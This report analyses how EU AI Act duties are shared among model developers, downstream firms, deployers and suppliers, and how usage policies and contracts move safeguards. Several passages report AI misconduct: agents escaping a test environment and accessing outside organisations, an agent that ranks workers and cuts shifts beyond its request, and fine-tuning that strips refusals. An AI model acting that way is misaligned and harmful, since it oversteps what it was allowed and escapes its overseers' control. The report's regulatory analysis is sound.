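Suppose the chat assistant's terms prohibit recruitment, but the seller's website features a customer that uses it to shortlist applicants. According to the draft, the assistant would probably be a high-risk system from the start. A customer using it for hiring therefore wouldn't be changing its purpose, so the repurposing rule wouldn't apply and the seller would remain the provider. The draft addresses classification and doesn't interpret the exception in Article 25(2). But a disclaimer too weak to keep a product out of the high-risk category seems unlikely to be clear enough for that exception.

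Sellers of general-purpose products therefore have a good reason to exclude high-risk uses in all their materials, since they can then avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help. But neither Article 25 nor paragraph 12 expressly requires the product to refuse such uses. A seller could exclude them in all its materials and still sell an assistant that ranks applicants on request. Schnurr wants guidance on whether sellers must back such restrictions with technical safeguards and, if so, how strong these must be.

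### Linked hospital systems and drifting agents

Article 25 assumes that someone did something identifiable to a system, such as modifying it or giving it a new purpose. In Schnurr's hospital case, nobody does anything that clearly counts. The hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own conformity assessment:

- a risk score estimates each patient's chance of death or major complications before surgery;
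- an anaesthesia adviser suggests doses and is more cautious with patients who have a high score;
- a ward alarm watches for deterioration after surgery, with tighter alert thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients;
- a bed planner supports decisions about intensive care beds and discharge, partly using the alarm's estimates.

The risk-score vendor then releases a routine update that recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of change in advance, so the update is unlikely to be a substantial modification. But the other vendors validated the anaesthesia adviser and the ward alarm on the old scores, so the alarm may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

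For example, the new score might put an 80-year-old in a lower risk class than the old one did. The ward alarm would then alert a nurse only after a larger deterioration, and the bed planner might suggest an earlier discharge. This could happen even if the new score were more accurate, because the alarm's thresholds were set for the old scores.

Each party has only part of the information needed to prevent this. The risk-score vendor may not know that an alarm depends on its score, and the alarm vendor, which knows its own thresholds, may not hear about the update. The hospital knows that it connected the systems but may not have the data to test them together. Schnurr says it isn't obvious where to locate the modification or how to divide responsibility between the vendors and whoever orchestrates the systems. The hospital is probably best placed to act, since it could insist on notice before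 updates and test the alarm against the new scores. Under Article 26 it must monitor each system according to that system's instructions, but those instructions may not cover the other three.

General-purpose assistants create a different problem, because their use can shift gradually. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. It's unclear when the company has changed the assistant's purpose and become a provider. If the threshold is low, many ordinary deployers would become providers, and have to carry out a conformity assessment, because of how a few employees work. But a company could run much of its hiring through an assistant that nobody has assessed for hiring if the threshold is high.

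AI agents make this harder because they can enter a high-risk area without anyone choosing it. Suppose a warehouse manager asks an agent with access to the company's systems to reduce overtime costs. The agent reads attendance and performance records, ranks the workers, and gives the worst-ranked fewer shifts. Allocating work on the basis of individual behaviour is a listed high-risk use, but the manager only asked about costs and the seller never offered the agent for managing staff. Schnurr concludes that the repurposing rule is poorly suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

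The draft classification guidelines would settle some of these cases. If the seller marketed the agent for any kind of office work without consistent exclusions, the agent would count as high-risk and the seller would be its provider. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft also covers interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. Cases are harder when the seller clearly excluded managing staff and the employer never decided to use the agent for it. An authority could say that the employer changed the purpose by giving the agent access to personnel records, but the text doesn't clearly support this.

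### Written agreements with suppliers

The provider of a high-risk system depends on its suppliers even if nobody modifies or repurposes anything. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The small firm would need such an agreement with its cloud host and apparently also with the model developer, which has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

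Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that under such agreements, suppliers could disclose the risks they have identified, how they tested for them, and what tends to make performance worse. They could also tell customers about updates without being asked, because customers can't ask about changes they don't know about.

Two of his points fill gaps in the duties described so far. A provider that uses a model through an API usually can't see the supplier's logs, so the agreement may be its only way to get them. Providers must also investigate serious incidents, but the Act requires suppliers to help only through Article 25(4). If the agreement doesn't cover incidents, the small firm may have to investigate a discriminatory ranking without the developer's help.

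Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and each supplier, which quickly becomes impractical. The small firm may have a contract with the cloud host but none with the model developer, and it may not know who supplied the developer's data. Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain of existing contracts, so the host would obtain from the developer what the small firm needs. He would also limit the duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

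This is more workable than asking a small firm to negotiate with companies it can't identify. But the developer would then owe the small firm nothing directly under Article 25(4), and the information would reach the firm only if the host's contract with the developer required it. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely does not address these earlier links and calls for guidance on them. The proposal would also reduce the duties of large technology suppliers, some of which are CERRE members.

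The Act exempts third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, so the small firm needs no agreement with the volunteers who maintain a free program for extracting text from CVs. The exemption doesn't extend to general-purpose AI models, so a developer that publishes such a model for anyone to download can still fall under Article 25(4). It's hard to see how the developer could make the required agreements if it doesn't know who has downloaded the model.

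Web services that an AI agent calls while it is running are another difficult case. An agent that screens applicants might look up a former employer through a search engine. The connection is momentary, and the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its results. Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible here. But the open-source exemption usually doesn't help, because a service can be free without being under an open-source licence. Recital 88 refers to inputs that the provider has "incorporated" into the system, which might exclude a service the agent finds for itself. For now, the requirement for a written agreement isn't applied to these services in practice, and it remains unclear whether it legally covers them.

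The exception for sellers that have ruled out high-risk use also conflicts with the rules for suppliers in Article 25(4), which contain no such exception. If a customer builds a hiring tool on a chat assistant whose seller prohibited this, the seller might owe nothing as the first provider but still have to help as a supplier. Schnurr would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses too, unless they have a contract concerning the high-risk system and their conduct or the circumstances show that they knew of the use and accepted it. Similarly, under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, what a company does can override its disclaimer.

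### The guidance that firms are waiting for

The Commission has promised guidelines on many of these questions. Its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists one set on responsibilities along the AI value chain and another on substantial modification. In May 2026 the draft classification guidelines still described the Article 25 guidelines as in preparation. Neither set seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

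The classification guidelines still seem to be a draft. The consultation on them ran until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), and the compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Only one of the delayed technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

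Article 25(4) also allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for agreements with suppliers. These would be especially useful to companies with as little bargaining power as the small firm. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them only as something the AI Office may develop, although providers were already asking their suppliers what they would do about the high-risk rules.

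## Which duties stay with the developer of a general-purpose model?

The developer whose model runs inside the hiring tool has its own duties under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, whether or not the model ends up in a high-risk product. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk rules for hiring do. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

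The duties apply to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, for example, does not count. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP also has "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

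| Duty of the developer | Which models | Exemption for open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file for the authorities | All | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | All | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | All | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Copyright policy | All | No |
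| Public summary of the training content | All | No |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Only those with systemic risk | No |

### Documents for the firms downstream

The small firm benefits most directly from the second duty in the table. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give firms that build on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy. The European Commission adds in its questions and answers on the guidelines that developers must supply this documentation proactively, so the small firm shouldn't have to ask for it.

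Article 53 expressly mentions evaluation results only for the authorities' file. Suppose the developer's tests show that the model rates CVs with foreign-sounding names lower. The result belongs in a file that the AI Office can request, but to get it, the small firm would have to argue that the bias is a "limitation" it needs to know about. That argument is probably right, although the developer can still claim that the details are trade secrets. The retailer isn't building an AI system, so it has no right to this documentation and depends on what the small firm puts in the instructions.

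### Extra duties for the most advanced models

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The legal text, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, covers risks from the development, marketing "or the use" of a model, so the developer remains responsible for some risks that arise after the sale.

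However, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The main examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Discrimination can be relevant when a developer lists possible risks, but a much weaker model could also rank job applicants unfairly. Bias in the hiring tool is therefore probably not a systemic risk, and preventing it remains mostly the job of the small firm and the retailer.

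The number of developers with these duties depends on the 10²⁵ threshold, which is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The experts who drafted the safety part of the Code of Practice assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

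### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how a developer can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

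Developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the Code, but they prove compliance differently. Signatories can point to the Code, while other developers must show the Commission "alternative adequate means". Relying on the Code isn't conclusive proof, however. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that only compliance with an official harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a developer meets its duties. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

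In practice, signing the Code mostly affects how the AI Office treats a developer. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) notes that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

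### Monitoring a model inside other firms' products

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of the Code's safety commitments. Signatories must consider the software that customers will build around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, because that software can change how well a safeguard works. They must also keep gathering information about the model's abilities and effects after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs, and records of customers breaking the use restrictions.

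If a developer sells its own product based on the model, it must monitor the model inside that product. The Code doesn't require the same for products that other firms build. The developer must consider the suggested methods but can choose among them, and it must document how the model fits into AI systems only "insofar as" it knows. A developer could probably comply without ever learning that the small firm's requests concern job applicants, so the Code does little to extend the developer's accountability horizon.

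The commitments on incidents have the same weakness. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has between two and 15 days to report:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

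These deadlines are short, but they start only when the developer learns of an incident. The Code requires signatories to make it easier for downstream firms and users to report incidents, for example by telling them about any direct reporting channels. Under the high-risk rules, the small firm will report incidents to the authorities, not to the developer, so the developer may not hear about them unless the firm volunteers the information or has agreed to share it.

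### Safeguards that other people can remove

A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against such attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. A developer that relies on a safeguard to justify a release must test whether the safeguard survives attempts to remove it. The testers must be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model.

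Robustness matters most for developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can add a filter, screen customers' fine-tuning data, or close an account. None of this is possible with a downloaded copy. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to unacceptable risk, but a developer can't recall thousands of private copies, so its last effective decision is whether to publish the weights.

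The commitment to protect a model against theft also ends once the weights are public, since there is nothing left to steal. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, so each more capable open release can relieve other developers of part of their security duties under the Code.

### Who is responsible inside the developer

Commitment 8 of the Code divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. A developer can arrange them in its own way, but the Code presumes that it has complied if it follows roughly this pattern:

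| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership, meaning day-to-day management of the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who may not also run research or products |
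| Assurance that the process works | An internal audit chief or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The separation between the second and third rows matters most, because a head of product who wants to launch on time has a reason to accept a doubtful test result, and the chief risk officer is there to challenge it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this allocation because it needs the most clarification. The report compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist.

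Commitment 8 also requires a signatory's board to oversee whether the people responsible, including the chief risk officer, get adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information. For relations with downstream firms, the Code only recognises that cooperation is important and "may involve" agreements to share information. A small downstream firm therefore has to rely on the Article 53 documentation and whatever it can negotiate.

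### When a modifier becomes the provider

The small firm might fine-tune the model on old job applications before building it into the tool. The Act doesn't settle who is then responsible for the model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, so the Commission has tried to settle it in guidelines. Under them, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

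Suppose the developer trained the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the small firm fine-tunes it with 10²¹:

10²¹ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.000033, or about 0.003%

The threshold would be 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times the 10²¹ the firm used. Yet the firm has done quite a lot of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the model has 400 billion weights, 10²¹ operations are enough for about 400 million tokens, or 400,000 job applications of a thousand tokens each.

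The small firm may not know how much computation the developer used. According to Freshfields, a modifier that can't estimate this should compare its own use with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and with a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) otherwise. The firm is well below both thresholds.

An earlier version of the test was much stricter. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes an April 2025 draft that set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The small firm would have exceeded that threshold by fine-tuning on four times as much text. Under the final guidelines, that amount of training would count as only 0.013% of the compute used to train the original model.

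A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties. Few companies could afford 10²⁵ operations of further training, and most of those that could are already large developers.

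The one-third test applies only to parties other than the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the original developer's later changes, including fine-tuning, remain part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer therefore stays responsible however much it changes the model. It may also keep the longer deadline for models released before August 2025. Clifford Chance thinks the guidelines support this unless the developer carries out a new large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives a model its general abilities.

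### Can a small change weaken safeguards without making anyone newly responsible?

Removing a model's refusals can take far less computation than the small firm used. Training the same model on a thousand examples of 500 tokens each would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.000004% of the computation used in its original training. Researchers have removed refusals from several models with similarly small sets of examples. The amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will still refuse to help someone build a weapon, though it indicates reasonably well how much the model has learned.

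The Commission's questions and answers suggest that such a modifier has no new duties. They state that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the one-third threshold. The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden.

The guidelines are more flexible than the questions and answers. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model, and systemic risk is one of the three properties that count. The computation threshold is only indicative, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. It also calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, though it is discussing which models count as general-purpose there, not modifiers. If someone removes the refusals that kept an advanced model from helping with biological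 weapons, the systemic risk could rise significantly even though the change took very little computation. The Commission could then reasonably treat the modifier as the provider, but a modifier who had read only the questions and answers would have little reason to expect this.

If the modifier isn't a model provider, the original developer still has to mitigate risks from the use of its model, and under the Code, the developer's safeguards must withstand foreseeable fine-tuning attacks. The developer can act on these duties when customers fine-tune the model through its own service. The small firm will be responsible for the hiring tool however little it fine-tunes the model, because it will be the provider of a high-risk system once the rules for those systems start.

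The gap is widest when someone downloads an advanced model, removes its refusals and publishes the result without building a product. This person is not responsible for a high-risk system and has used far too little computation to meet the indicative test. The original developer may have done everything the Code required before release, and it has no control over the new copy.

### Developers that exclude the EU

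A similar transfer can happen even if the small firm doesn't modify the model. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies its model to the small firm outside the EU, and the firm then sells the hiring tool in Europe. The developer normally remains the model's provider, even if it never marketed the model in Europe. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other firms' systems, the guidelines treat the small firm as the provider, as Clifford Chance explains.

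The small firm would then need a technical file on how the model was trained and tested, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. It didn't train the model and may be unable to get this information from a developer that told it not to sell in Europe. The rule therefore gives the firm a strong reason to choose another model, which may be its most useful effect. The rule resembles the exception in Article 25 for sellers that rule out high-risk use.

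### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to 高, it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models and require access to them (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is the same as for providers of high-risk AI systems.

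The EU unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff just before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit, along with higher pay and faster hiring to compete for technical talent.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents some model developers. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September and that more than 30 developers received them. Some concerned safety and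 security, and others copyright and transparency. The requests went to companies that develop or market models, so a firm that only builds on someone else's model would not have received one.

The AI Office soon faced harder cases involving AI agents. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

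Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and its text supports both sides. Article 55 includes risks from the development of a model, which seems to cover testing. But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An unreleased model that escapes during a test might fall outside the rules, even if it does more damage than a released one.

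In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. As of early December, the Commission doesn't seem to have fined a developer or restricted a model.

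A downstream firm can now complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel if it thinks the developer's documentation falls short of Article 53. The channel also covers copyright policies and cybersecurity. The firm doesn't need a contract with the developer, which helps if it reaches the model through a cloud host. It may still hesitate to complain about a company whose model its whole product depends on.

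A complaint can also cover only what the small firm can notice. The firm can tell that a document is missing, but not whether the developer ran its safety tests honestly or reported the correct figure for training computation. The open letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

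## Can contracts and terms of use move a safeguard?

The developer of the model inside the hiring tool also sets usage policies, which the small firm and the retailer accept by using the model. These policies can give customers new duties without a new law, and they take effect much faster than the AI Act's rules for hiring. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy archive ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Both require human review of important employment decisions, a year before the Act's duty to assign a competent overseer applies.

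### What developers ask of their customers

Anthropic's list of high-risk uses includes "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". If the hiring tool runs on Anthropic's model Claude, a qualified person must meaningfully review each recommendation before anyone acts on it, and have the authority to change it. Applicants must also be told that AI was involved, though not which model. The policy waives the review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for hiring, so the recruiter must review the candidates the tool advances as well as those it rejects.

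OpenAI's policy prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and employment is one of those areas. The policy doesn't specify how qualified the reviewer must be, and it doesn't generally require telling people about AI decisions. If the small firm switched from Claude to an OpenAI model, it could lose its contractual duty to inform applicants without anyone having decided that applicants no longer need to know.

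Neither policy settles whether the small firm or the retailer does the review. Anthropic counts both businesses that build on Claude and the end users of their products as "users", and its high-risk requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude for such recommendations. The AI Act at least has one party design the oversight and the other staff it. Under the usage policy, the two firms must decide between themselves who does the review, and each could assume the other has done it.

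Both developers also have rules for products that children use, which would cover an AI toy. Anthropic requires businesses that let minors interact with its models to follow additional guidelines, and OpenAI prohibits exposing minors to graphic violence or sexual content. In March 2026 OpenAI published safety policies for teenagers that other firms can add to their prompts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes these as a starting point that doesn't include all of OpenAI's internal safeguards. A firm that copies them and does nothing else may protect teenagers less well than OpenAI does in its own products.

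Content filtering mostly stays with the developer as long as it runs the model. Anthropic blocks some outputs in real time and prohibits customers from bypassing its safeguards, though security and life sciences researchers can apply for adjusted ones. This changes when a developer publishes the weights. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned that businesses might need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models, but nothing in a downloaded model forces them to do so.

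OpenAI used to check customers' products before launch. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications, according to the changelog in its policy. It relied on monitoring instead. The latest version again requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models. A firm that only builds a model into its own product doesn't need approval on the second ground, so OpenAI may learn what the hiring tool does only after the tool has started ranking people.

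### What the developer can see

A developer has to notice a violation before acting on it. Even if it reads every request, it can see only some of the conduct its policy requires.

| Safeguard | What the requests might reveal | What they don't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | That the tool ranks applicants | Whether the recruiter opened a file before rejecting someone |
| Telling people about AI | A notice, if the model wrote it | Whether anyone sent the notice |
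| Protecting minors | Clues to a user's age | The user's actual age, or the age checks in the product |
| Leaving filters in place | Attempts to get around them | Changes to a copy that the customer runs itself |

Monitoring is therefore much better at catching a user who asks for malware than at catching an employer that skips the review. It can also miss harmful requests that look harmless. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives the example of a phishing email that looks identical to an ordinary one.

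When a cloud provider hosts a model, the developer can lose sight of much of what customers do with it. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, but those customers' requests may go to the host's servers. In 2025, Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models, stated that model developers had no access to customers' prompts or the answers. Amazon ran its own automated abuse detection. In such an arrangement, only the host can see customers breaking the developer's rules, so the developer can't act unless the host passes on what it finds.

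Customers can also limit what the host sees. Microsoft stored some prompts on its Azure OpenAI service to monitor for abuse, but in 2025 it let approved customers turn off the storage and human review. Customers such as hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, and Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that monitoring means examining potentially confidential information. A filter can still check each request as it arrives. But if nobody keeps the requests, it's much harder to investigate a complaint or notice a pattern over several weeks, such as a tool that keeps ranking older applicants last.

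A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends no data to the developer. The licence may still prohibit certain uses. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, for example, prohibit removing the model's safety measures, but Meta would have to learn about a violation from someone else.

### Suspending an account or going to court

If a developer finds a violation, its most practical remedy is to close the account. Both developers reserve this power, and OpenAI allows appeals. Closing an account is quick and doesn't require proof of damage in court, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a downloaded copy of the model. It's a strong threat against a small firm whose only product depends on the model, although it would also cut off every retailer that uses the product, including those that followed the rules.

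Lawsuits are a much weaker threat. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, despite many open violations. Image models whose licences prohibited harmful uses had produced large numbers of fake intimate images of real people, but the San Francisco City Attorney, not a model developer, sued websites that offered such images.

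Henderson and Lemley think developers have a weak legal case, mainly because they probably don't own what they are trying to control. In the United States, copyright generally requires a human author, so most model output has no copyright. The weights may not have any either, since a court could treat them as purely functional. A normal software licence works because anyone who breaks its terms loses permission to copy a protected work, but nobody needs that permission if the work has no copyright.

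The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are effectively copyright claims. In 2024, a California judge rejected claims by the social media company X against a firm that had collected and sold public posts. He held that X, which didn't own the posts, was trying to create a private copyright system through its terms. Developers' bans on using outputs to train competing models look similar, so Henderson and Lemley expect those bans to fail most often.

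Safety terms, such as a clause requiring a recruiter to review rankings, have a better chance because they restrict how someone uses an output, not whether they copy it. The small firm is also easier to sue than a stranger who found a model's output online, because it agreed to the developer's terms. But the developer would have to show what it lost when the recruiter skipped the review, and the main loss falls on the applicant, who usually isn't a party to the contract and can't enforce it.

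Henderson and Lemley find other legal routes no more promising. The main US anti-hacking law prohibits entering parts of a computer system without permission, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms isn't enough to violate it. The US Copyright Office has also taken the position that getting around a model's guardrails doesn't violate the ban on breaking copy protection.

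Developers may also prefer not to sue over breaches of their terms. Many of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms prohibited it, so a ruling that online terms are binding could be used against them. Henderson and Lemley expect developers to enforce their bans on competition well before their safety terms. This is a serious problem for any policy that relies on private enforcement, because the developer decides which violations to pursue.

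The terms still have some effect, because many businesses will follow them to avoid a dispute, even one they would probably win. Terms can also discourage people who are trying to make a model safer. OpenAI's policy, for example, prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but allows model evaluation. The small firm can presumably check its rankings for bias, but it might hesitate to try to make the model misbehave, which a customer responsible for safety needs to be able to do.

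Legislation can strengthen a contract term by requiring the provider to enforce it. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to include a licence term that obliges licensees to keep the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed this ability, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

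### Who pays when something goes wrong

Contracts are better at moving the cost of a failure than at moving a safeguard. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the public terms of 86 products, including ChatGPT and Claude. Newman and Sawicki chose popular web products and others that a technology law firm was tracking, and collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two research assistants coded each set of terms before Newman and Sawicki reviewed the results.

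| Term | Share of the 86 products |
|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Rules out whole categories of damages, such as lost profits | 96.5% |
| Expressly lets the provider, but not the user, change the terms | 88.4% |
| Makes the user cover certain claims against the provider | 87.2% |
| Rules out negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Sets or caps the amount of damages | 83.7% |
| Makes the provider cover copyright claims over the output | 2.3% |

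The caps are low. Adobe Firefly, an image generator, limited damages to the higher of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous three months. A business paying $200 a month could recover at most $600. Some products had fixed caps, ranging from $50 to $500.

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims against another party. In 80% of the indemnity clauses, use of the service alone could trigger that promise. If rejected applicants sued the model developer and the small firm had accepted such a clause, the developer could demand that the firm pay. The clause gives the firm a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help it correct a bias inside the model. The firm may also be unable to pay a large claim, which would make the indemnity worth little to the developer.

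About two-thirds of the terms also contained a clause that cancels earlier promises. Suppose a salesperson assures the retailer that the tool has passed a bias test. If the written contract doesn't mention the test and includes such a clause, the retailer may have no contract claim when the assurance turns out to be false. US courts generally enforce these clauses.

The terms weren't one-sided in every respect. Just over half required arbitration for some disputes, compared with 66% in an earlier study of other online services, and clauses on the cost of arbitration were mostly neutral. Some of the harsher terms may fail in court, because the law limits how far a firm can contract out of liability.

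These figures describe standard terms published online. Newman and Sawicki left out four enterprise products that rely heavily on private contracts, as well as the cloud AI services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The small firm may well get its model through one of those services, and a large retailer would probably negotiate better terms. No comparable study of negotiated AI supply contracts seems to exist, so it's unclear how often customers with more bargaining power get real warranties or higher caps.

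Most providers can change their terms unilaterally, so they can also change who is responsible for a safeguard. OpenAI published its latest policy 30 days before it took effect, but the providers of more than half the products in the study could change their terms without meaningful notice. A usage policy does not replace the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires, because it mostly lists the customer's obligations, not the information the supplier must provide.

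### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had far more bargaining power than a retailer. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which would have left only the law and the department's own rules as limits.

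Both positions are reasonable. A use can be lawful and still be too dangerous for the model, and the developer may know more than the customer about how the model fails. But an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters and courts for its military decisions. The department also worried that a supplier that controls the model might stop it from working during an operation.

The talks failed, and in February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

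On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of Anthropic's supply chain risk designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude because it dislikes the restrictions, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). But the government can't punish Anthropic by telling military contractors to avoid unrelated business with it.

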